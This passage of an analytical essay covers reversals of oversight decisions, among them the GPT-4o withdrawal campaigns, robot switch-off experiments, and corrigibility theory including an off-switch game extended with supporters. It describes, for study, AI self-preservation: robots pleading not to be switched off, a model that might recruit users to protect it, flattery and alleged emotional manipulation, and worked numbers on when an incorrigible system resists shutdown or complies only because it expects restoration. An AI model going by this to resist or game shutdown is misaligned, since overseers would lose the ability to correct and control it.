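The two orders that did not stay in force affected far more people, but that does not fully explain the outcome, because the 1969 cyclamate ban also affected millions of consumers and stayed in force. Cummings attributes the difference largely to whether a substitute was available. When the FDA banned cyclamate, soft-drink companies raced each other to sell diet drinks sweetened with saccharin instead. When the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, they had no substitute, so they fought the ban together.

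A substitute for a banned product can be the same substance sold in another way. Canada banned saccharin in soft drinks but let pharmacies sell it for people to add themselves. Soft-drink companies brought out drinks with less sugar, and unsweetened ones to which customers could add saccharin. The Canadian restrictions went ahead on the same evidence that Congress would not let the FDA act on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries have different political systems, but Canadians had less reason to fight a ban that let them keep sweetening their drinks.

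Cruise also fits the pattern, since San Franciscans could still take a taxi or a driverless car from its competitor Waymo. TikTok fits it only partly. Viewers could watch short videos elsewhere, but creators, many of whom earned their living from the app, could not take their audiences with them.

A permit system helps a regulator because a suspension stays in force if officials do nothing. After California suspended Cruise's permits, the cars had to stay off the road unless an official restored the permits. TikTok, by contrast, stayed available unless an official penalised the companies that carried it. A politician who wanted to save TikTok only had to keep the attorney general from acting. One who wanted to save Cruise would have had to get somebody to declare the cars safe, and would have shared the blame for any later accident.

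Speed also mattered, though it probably helps only when the regulator can keep the product off the market while the product's supporters organise. The FDA needed months to turn its announcement into a rule, and the industry used that time to organise. The TikTok law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, a period that happened to end the day before a new president took office. The Italian and Californian orders took effect almost at once, before anyone could mount a campaign. OpenAI's board also acted quickly, but its decision was still reversed.

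OpenAI could satisfy the Garante by changing some notices and settings, which cost far less than staying out of Italy. ByteDance also had a clear way to comply, but it meant giving up control of a business worth billions. Saccharin's manufacturers could not change saccharin to satisfy the regulator. When complying is cheap, a company has little reason to spend money on a political campaign, and its users can see when they will get the product back.

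### Rules that changed before anyone had to obey them

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. The obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 a group of large European companies called for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said there would be no pause, but it proposed one in November.

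The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as machinery and medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The bans stayed in force. Lawmakers had therefore taken back part of an earlier decision, but they had not reversed the removal of an AI system, because nobody had used the postponed rules to stop one.

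California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, among other things. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California opposed it. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

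SB 1047's opponents got the veto they wanted, but it prevented an oversight decision rather than reversing one. Under California's constitution, the governor's approval is part of making a law, and a bill he vetoes dies unless two-thirds of each house vote to override him. The saccharin case differs because, although the FDA had not finished its ban when Congress intervened, the Delaney clause had been law for almost twenty years and already required the FDA to act, while nothing in California law yet required what SB 1047 proposed.

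If Newsom had signed the bill and the legislature had repealed it a year later, the legislature would have overridden the law. The repeal would have reversed a removal only if somebody had first used the law to stop a model.

### Capture or democratic correction

When public authorities suspend or withdraw an order, the regulated industry may have taken control of its own regulation, which political scientists call capture. The economist George Stigler argued in an influential 1971 article that industries often get the regulation they want, because a company with millions at stake will spend heavily on influence while each consumer has too little at stake to pay attention. But such a reversal can also be democracy working properly. Regulators make mistakes, experts may care less than the public about cost or convenience, and an order that most people reject after hearing the reasons for it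 is hard to defend as serving them.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a demanding standard for claims of regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Evidence of lobbying meets only part of the last condition, because companies lobby against bad rules as well as good ones.

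The industry paid for a large campaign against banning saccharin, and Cummings argues that the campaign turned a scientific question about cancer into one about personal freedom. But most people in national surveys preferred a warning label to a ban, and Congress chose a label. The surveys were taken after the campaign had begun, so they don't show how far the industry created that preference. Polls from the days before the first advertisements would help show whether people already held it.

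Hindsight does not settle the matter either. Saccharin turned out not to be dangerous to people at ordinary doses, but Congress did not know that in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment had just told it that saccharin was a potential cause of cancer in humans, and that nobody could reliably estimate the size of the risk. A legislator who reasonably concluded that a small, uncertain risk was each person's own business would have voted the same way as one who simply counted constituents' letters. Records of what legislators asked the experts, and whether the answers changed any votes, would be more informative than the later science.

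The TikTok postponements also had some public support. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who wanted a ban fell from 50 percent in March 2023 to 34 percent in early 2025. But Congress could have repealed the law or allowed more extensions, and it did neither. The president suspended a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld, which is a weak form of democratic correction even if voters approved. Some of the investors in the sale had also raised money for Trump's campaign or invested in his family's businesses, OPB reported. This does not prove that they received a favour, but evidence that officials turned down a better offer from buyers without such connections would considerably strengthen the case for capture.

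If missing standards were the real reason for the EU's delay, lawmakers should have postponed only the rules that depend on them, and only until the standards were ready. The Commission's proposal came close to this by tying the start of the rules to the availability of the standards, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as outer limits. The negotiators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but give them the full delay even if the standards arrive early. A further postponement after the standards are ready would suggest capture.

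An order's survival also doesn't show that it was right. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Sweeteners Fact Sheet*, scientists have concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer, and many other countries allow it, but the United States has never approved it again. Its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, was still fighting the ban fifteen years later. The soft-drink companies and their customers had switched to saccharin long before then and had little reason to help.

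## Users who want a withdrawn AI model back

People who wanted to keep saccharin or TikTok needed politicians to step in. Users of a commercial AI model can pressure the overseer directly, because they pay the company that decides whether to withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice in little more than six months. It reversed the first removal for paying customers within days, but did not reverse the second.

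### August 2025

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled text, images and speech, and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Users had no notice period (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025), and their old conversations now opened in GPT-5. OpenAI kept GPT-4o running for developers, who could still reach it through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

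Complaints filled a question-and-answer session that OpenAI's staff held on Reddit. On 8 August, Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. Subscribers first had to turn it on in their settings, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. By 12 August it was back in the main menu for everyone on a paid plan, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that he also admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

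People on the free plan lost the model in the first removal, on the same day as paying users, but they never got it back.

### February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that its newer models let people adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

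Supporters revived a petition that one of them had started in April 2025. It had 21,900 signatures shortly after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Users also shared proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions and posted large numbers of comments on one of Altman's livestreams. OpenAI withdrew the model on the planned date anyway. Two weeks later, just over thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes.

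*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位, describes how the campaign continued but asked for less. Supporters first wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. Some then petitioned OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, but had only 472 signatures by October. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked the company to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. Publication would have permanently ended OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model. By October, OpenAI had not replied, and the main petition had gained only about 2,000 signatures since February.

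OpenAI has also been withdrawing the model from its remaining users. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI plans to remove the last two general-purpose versions from the API on 14 January 2027. It gave developers three months' notice of that date, although it normally promises at least six months for generally available models.

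### Why the second removal held

A large public protest was not enough to bring the model back a second time, even though it was no quieter than the first. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, and found the most activity around the February retirement. The count may understate the first protest, since the hashtag was new in August and many people complained without it.

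The most obvious difference between the two removals is that users had no notice in August and fifteen days' notice in February. The six months between the removals probably mattered more, because two weeks is a short time to rebuild working habits and also gives opponents time to organise. OpenAI said some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models, and the restoration gave them that time.

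The replacement had also improved. On GPT-5's first day, the system that chooses which version of the model answers a question broke down, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who lost GPT-4o that day were comparing it with a faulty product. By February they had GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints, though many still did not consider it equivalent.

The number of people affected had also fallen sharply. In August, OpenAI took away GPT-4o, which had been most users' default model. In January, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it, but that figure understates demand. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and campaigners complained that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so that they had to switch back by hand. If one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose the model. If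 ChatGPT still had the 700 million weekly users that Willison gives for August 2025, 0.1 percent would be 700,000 people, about thirty times the number who signed the petition.

OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping GPT-4o had also weakened. The first removal spoiled the launch of its most important product, and the company restored the model while subscribers were cancelling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. At 20 dollars a month for the Plus plan, every 100,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI 2 million dollars a month. By February, fewer subscribers had a reason to cancel over GPT-4o, and keeping it had become riskier. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of letting the model manipulate users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its retirement announcement, so we can only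 guess whether they influenced the decision.

Cancelling a subscription is also less risky than joining a walkout, where an employee who acts alone may lose her job for nothing. A subscriber who cancels alone still saves 20 dollars a month, so users do not need to be confident that others will join them. But each user can withhold very little, so they are powerful only in large numbers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages, first from free users, then from individual subscribers, then from organisations, and it is now withdrawing the model from developers, the last group. Whether or not OpenAI planned this, it had a similar effect to the divide-and-rule strategy in Weingast's model of government, because at each stage some of the people who valued GPT-4o still had it and had less reason to protest.

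All these conditions changed together, so two removals are not enough to tell which one mattered most. A third case may help a little. OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's two older voice modes on 11 December 2026, with about a month's notice, and says that nearly all users have moved to the newer one. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reported that a small but vocal group is objecting. If OpenAI restores the old modes despite their low usage, low usage will look less decisive than it did in February.

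### What users said they were losing

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. Most posts, 59 percent, fitted none of them. About 13 percent showed dependence on GPT-4o for work, such as a creative business built around its style. About 27 percent showed attachment to it as a companion, and 6 percent showed both. Many of the attached users wrote about the model as they might about a dead friend.

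Lai also found that people who complained about losing their choice of model were more likely to protest in terms of rights, for instance by demanding consent or a say in the decision. Such language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 percent of those that did not. The difference came mainly from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also used the language of rights. Posts that mentioned lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or talk of betrayal.

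This suggests that an overseer could avoid some anger by letting people opt out for a while, even if it could do nothing about their attachment. But the result is only a correlation between kinds of wording. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to claiming a right, so the two measures may partly capture the same attitude. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, averaging nearly four posts each, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than most users.

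Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent referred to trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent to its way of interacting or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent to the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together. (A post could count towards two reasons.)

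Wu and Lai both found that users wrote about relationships more often than about work, though their percentages are not directly comparable because they used different categories. Wu also found that people wanted more than the model's return. In 46 percent of the posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 percent in which they asked for continued access. They rarely asked for compensation.

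Wu's collection is large, but it too includes only people who used the hashtag, and they posted almost ten times each on average, so its size does not make it representative. The sorting of the posts has also been only partly checked. One person independently classified 200 posts by the reasons given and agreed moderately well with a panel of five AI models, but nobody had yet checked the sorting by demand in the same way.

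Both studies found little discussion of moving to another company's product. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so that no competitor could offer it. One wrote, of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Such users have little leverage over OpenAI while the model is available, because leaving would mean giving it up. Once OpenAI has withdrawn the model, that reason not to cancel is gone. A company could therefore fear cancellations after a removal more than protests before it.

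### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by running GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through the same 14 scripted ten-message conversations, five times each. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side, covering situations such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. An automated judge scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

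| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. GPT-4o was more cautious about giving advice but worse at noticing danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, its score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in the same conversation.

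These results do not prove that users imagined the change. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference. The judge was an AI system made by the first author's company, and no human raters checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation and did not replace GPT-4o for subscribers. The GPT-4o in the test may also not have been the version users missed because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never offered developers a fixed copy of the later ChatGPT version.

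Users may also have meant something else by empathy. The judge looked for replies that recognised and acknowledged a person's feelings, whereas users might miss a model's jokes, emoji or familiar phrases. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent replies included a few unusually moving ones, which people remembered. That is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and it inspired no comparable movement. They say this is because few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini.

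The finding about crises matters more to an overseer than the one about empathy. Users can easily tell whether a reply feels warm, but someone in distress is in a bad position to notice that the model has missed a warning sign, so affection for a model is poor evidence that it is safe to keep.

### Experiments on switching off a robot

Psychologists and engineers have used robots to study what people do when they can switch a machine off themselves, which social media posts cannot show. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that recruited 49 people, mostly from a Dutch university, and analysed results from 38. Each participant spent eight minutes playing a code-breaking game with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions, in either an agreeable or a pushy manner.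 Participants had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. An experimenter then told them over a walkie-talkie to turn it off, and the robot began to plead with them.

Every participant switched the robot off, but those with the clever, agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those whose robot was neither. The longer average comes from only eight people, whose times varied widely, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. The robot pleaded with every participant, so the experiment could not show whether pleading made a difference.

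Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, Nao, which behaved either sociably or like a machine. They could then choose whether to switch it off. For about half the participants, the robot objected, saying it was afraid of the dark and begging them not to switch it off.

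Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent, according to Slashdot's *New study finds its harder to turn off a robot when its*. That is 30 percent who left it on, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive are less likely to* (2018), participants most often said they felt sorry for the robot, and next most often that they did not want to act against its will. A couple of participants did not want to spoil the experiment.

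The second experiment did not directly replicate the first, and their results on friendliness conflict. People in the Dutch study hesitated longer over an agreeable robot, but those in the German study hesitated longest when a machine-like robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that an emotional plea from such a robot clashed with the impression people had already formed. The effect of a friendly manner will remain uncertain until someone repeats both designs with larger groups.

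Instructions may explain why nobody refused in the first experiment. Bartneck's participants had an order to switch the robot off, which they were free to ignore, while Horstmann's could choose whether to do it. Other experiments that Horstmann and colleagues review support this explanation. When researchers told people to give a robot what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks, every participant went up to the maximum, despite visible discomfort. In another study, everyone followed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. An engineer clearly ordered to shut down a model might likewise feel sorry for it and still obey.

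These experiments leave much uncertain about today's AI systems. Ten minutes with a robot is very different from a year of private conversations, and a modern chatbot could tailor its objection to the person reading it. That might make the appeal more effective, although people who talk to machines every day might find it less striking than students did in 2018. The participants could also decide for themselves whether to switch the robot off, whereas GPT-4o's most devoted users had to influence a company whose staff might not share their feelings.

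### Attracting supporters and recruiting them

Anyone who concludes from the campaign that GPT-4o defended itself by winning people over is making three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The first claim is that users resisted the removal. They did, and in August 2025 they got the model back for paying customers.

A second claim, that GPT-4o's manner of speaking helped to cause their attachment, is likely true. In Wu's study, nearly a third of the posts that gave a reason mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the style as people-pleasing, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it made the model flatter users too much. But people had also spent more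 than a year with GPT-4o and then lost it suddenly, and either could have strengthened their attachment. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly give new users a warmer or a cooler version of the same model and measure months later how much they would pay to keep it.

None of these studies supports the third claim, that the model sought protection. Lai and Wu analysed what users wrote, not what GPT-4o wrote to them. Keeman and Keeman scored GPT-4o's replies to scripted messages unrelated to its retirement. The robots did plead for themselves, but the experimenters had written the words. In its GPT-5 launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which shows only that the model could write about its end on request.

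A system attracts supporters when people want to keep it because they find it useful or pleasant. It recruits them when it acts to make people protect it, for example by bringing up its own retirement and urging them to campaign. If a company trains a model to give answers that people like, people may grow attached to it, which would make the model harder for the company to withdraw. This can look like self-protection even if nothing in the model is directed at survival.

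Conversation records could reveal recruitment. One sign would be that GPT-4o brought up its retirement unprompted, or encouraged users to cancel their subscriptions, more often after OpenAI announced the date. Helping with a petition that a user had asked it to write would not count. Whether the model recruited supporters or merely attracted them affects how an overseer responds. Recruitment would be a fault in the model that training might correct, and it would test the principle that an AI should not manipulate its overseers. Attraction can make a model harder to remove even when the model fully accepts shutdown.

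### A product decision or an act of oversight?

A sceptic could say that none of this concerns oversight. OpenAI replaced an old product with a new one, some customers complained, and the company changed its mind, as companies often do. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, and the company had not declared the model too dangerous to offer.

That is correct, and it limits what the case can show, but the mechanism is the same as in other reversals. OpenAI had an undisputed right to withdraw the model, and the withdrawal took effect at once, but people who controlled something the company needed got the decision reversed.

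Whether a company is right to bring back a product depends partly on why it withdrew it. When a company withdraws a product because it thinks customers will prefer the new one, their complaints are evidence that it was wrong. The complaints also threaten its income, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August because it had learned something or because it gave in to pressure. If OpenAI had instead withdrawn GPT-4o because the model failed to notice when users were suicidal, customers' affection for the model would not have been evidence against the decision, but their cancellations would have cost OpenAI just as much.

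There were also some safety concerns about GPT-4o. Shortly before first removing the model, OpenAI admitted that it sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but the company brought it back within days. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

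OpenAI did keep one safety measure despite opposition from the same users. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users petitioned against this, and about a fifth of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand opposed this or similar interference with the model. Turley defended it as a safety mechanism. OpenAI may have been firmer here because safety was at stake. But the measure was also easier to defend than a full withdrawal, since subscribers who disliked it still had GPT-4o for everything else and would have lost it by cancelling.

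## Corrigibility and the off switch when others can switch the system back on

GPT-4o's users fought to keep a model that, as far as anyone knows, did nothing to stay in service. Theorists who study AI shutdown have mostly worried about the reverse, a system that resists people who want to turn it off. Their goal is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. They have defined it, proved that some versions are hard to achieve, and proposed designs. But their models usually end when the system shuts down, so they leave out what happens if other people restart it.

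### Four conditions and a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible system. The system must accept its programmers' corrections, must not manipulate or deceive them, must help to keep safety measures working, and must preserve their ability to shut it down. Any new systems it creates must be corrigible too.

A system with almost any goal has a reason to break these conditions, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no such incentive. They objected to penalising the system for deceiving people or blocking the button, because it would still gain from misleading its programmers and would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

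"Corrigibility" studies a simple case, a system with a shutdown button. The system should do its job until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and any systems it builds should obey the button too.

It is hard to decide how highly the system should value shutting down. Suppose it expects to score 10 by finishing its task. If it scores only 3 for shutting down when the programmers press the off button, it has a reason to deceive them or disable the button. If it scores 15, it has a reason to make them press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a score of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

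Even that solution is fragile. *Human Control* notes that an indifferent system has no reason to maintain equipment it would use only during a shutdown, or to avoid building successors that ignore the button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that in one simple version of this design, the system would use the button's parts for something else if that were even slightly more useful.

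*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that extend the difficulty to a wider class of systems. Roughly, a system that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. ("Prefer" here refers only to how the system chooses.) A system that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the system is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. All three theorems depend on conditions about how the system chooses, so designers can use them to identify which conditions to try to break.

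Two of Thornley's simplifications matter a lot when a system has supporters. He assumes that pressing the button shuts the system down at once, and he doesn't model what happens afterwards. He also assumes that "we humans all want the same things", though he says this is false.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an incentive to accept shutdown in the AI's uncertainty about what people want. Their game has two players, an AI and a human. The AI is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to the human. It wants to do what is best for her but does not know *U*, while she does. The AI moves first and has three options:

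- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the AI off when it is worth −10. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. An AI that cares only about the human's interests does better by waiting and not disabling the switch.

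In general, if the human is rational, the AI's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good or the expected harm from those in which it is bad, whichever is smaller. Here these are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

Waiting is worthwhile because the human's decision carries information about the action. If a coin toss decided whether the AI could go ahead, waiting would yield only half of 2, because the result would be unrelated to whether the action was good. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e* in both cases, waiting yields 6 − 10*e*, and the AI does better by acting at once if *e* is above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool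 and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Confidence also weakens the incentive. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. If it thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

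### When the incentive to wait disappears

Neth points out that this small advantage could disappear if the assistant mishears the answer. In the second hotel example, the assistant would do better to book without asking if it confused yes and no just over 1 percent of the time. Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning what people want. The proof assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gave special weight to the worst case, or that allowed for faults in its own reasoning, could sometimes prefer to choose without learning more.

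Carey raised a more practical objection. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, but the game assumes that the AI has the right idea of what it is uncertain about. In Carey's example, there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's objective. In half of the cases with this error, the AI ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The average loss across all cases is therefore 2.5, which is more than the human could gain from the AI. If the designers make the AI shut down on command regardless of its objective, the human can again expect to benefit. But a faulty AI may then find a way to avoid the situations in which the command works.

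The AI may also know things that the human does not. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

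| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on a new system and refuse on an old one, which yields 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational. The problem would disappear if the assistant could tell the user everything it knows. Garber and colleagues show that when it can't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

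Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses such problems by not relying on the AI's estimate of what is best. His system has five separate goals in strict order of priority: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task well. No gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. Nayebi proved that in a single round such a system always waits and leaves the switch alone, even if the human knows less than it does. Over many rounds, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the system has learned its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts an existing goal into one under which the AI accepts shutdown, but the method needs an extension to cover systems that the AI creates.

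Nayebi's guarantees cover the system he designed. If an attacker has modified it, no general method can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi also proved that a corrigible system may not be beneficial, since it can defer to an overseer who approves something harmful. To show that people benefit, he has to assume a vigilant overseer, one who calls for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.

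### Adding supporters to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a second human as a possible complication and left it to future work. The following unpublished extension uses invented numbers for illustration. It adds supporters who want the system running and who undo a shutdown with probability *r*. If they succeed, the system restarts and takes the action that the shutdown had prevented.

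In the good case nothing changes. The overseer allows the action, which contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6. In the bad case the overseer switches the system off, but with probability *r* the supporters restore it and the loss of 10 follows, which contributes −0.4 × 10*r*. Waiting for the overseer's decision is therefore worth

6 − 4*r*.

If there is no chance of reversal, this is 6, as before. If reversal is certain, it is 2, the same as if the AI had ignored the overseer. The off switch then adds nothing, even though the system has obeyed every instruction and the switch has worked every time.

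Supporters can also make a well-meaning AI less inclined to wait. Its gain from waiting is now 4 × (1 − *r*), so even a small loss from delay can outweigh it. If that loss is 0.4, an AI designed on the off-switch game's principles does better by acting at once when *r* is above 0.9. Nayebi's system would still wait, because it ranks waiting above everything else.

So far the overseer has lost nothing by pressing the switch. In practice it may lose revenue, staff or political support, whether or not the shutdown lasts. Suppose these losses amount to 4. When the action is harmful, an overseer that does nothing loses 10. One that presses loses 4 for certain and a further 10 with probability *r*, so it presses only if 4 + 10*r* is less than 10, or *r* is below 0.6.

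| Probability of reversal (*r*) | Value of waiting if pressing is free | Overseer's expected loss from pressing in the bad case, at a cost of 4 | Does it press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 12 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | No |

At *r* = 0.8, the overseer rationally does nothing, even though it knows that the action is harmful and has a working switch that the system would obey. It is no longer vigilant in Nayebi's sense. *Human Control* also relies on vigilance to prove that people benefit from a system they can shut down. Supporters can therefore remove the basis for both guarantees without changing the AI.

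In the extension, the overseer never makes a mistake, so supporters can never help by undoing a shutdown. Suppose instead that the overseer wrongly stops a quarter of the good actions, and that there is again no penalty for pressing. Waiting is then worth 4.5 without supporters, 2 if supporters undo every shutdown, and 6 if they undo only the mistaken ones. Whether reversals do harm thus depends on how well supporters can tell a mistaken shutdown from a justified one.

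### What compliance reveals

An overseer who switches a system off to see whether it resists learns much less about its corrigibility if the system expects to be switched back on.

Suppose a system is not corrigible and cares only about continuing to run. It assigns a loss of 100 to permanent shutdown and an expected loss of 20 to resisting, because the attempt might fail and lead its developer to retrain it. If it expects supporters to restore it with probability *r*, its expected loss from complying is 100 × (1 − *r*). It will resist if *r* is below 0.8 and comply if *r* is higher.

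Suppose an overseer thinks this system is as likely to be corrigible as not. If the system expects a permanent shutdown and complies anyway, the overseer can conclude that it is corrigible, since an incorrigible system would have resisted. If the system puts its chance of restoration at 90 percent, either kind would comply, so the overseer should still think the odds are even. Similarly, an executive who leaves quietly because he expects the staff to bring him back has not shown that he respects the board's authority.

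Real systems will not calculate this precisely, and some may have no expectations about restoration. The example also assumes that a restored system comes back unchanged. A system that accepted a pause could still resist a change to its goals, since its supporters might bring back a system that no longer pursued the original goals. Accepting such a change would be stronger evidence of corrigibility than accepting a shutdown that everyone expects to be brief.

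### From company boards to AI systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* draws a parallel between AI systems and employees. An employer can protect a company from an incorrigible employee by ending the employee's contract. Cases such as OpenAI's show that this power depends on other people. The argument for extending this to AI has four premises:

1. Shutting down an AI system, and keeping it shut down, requires people to cooperate.
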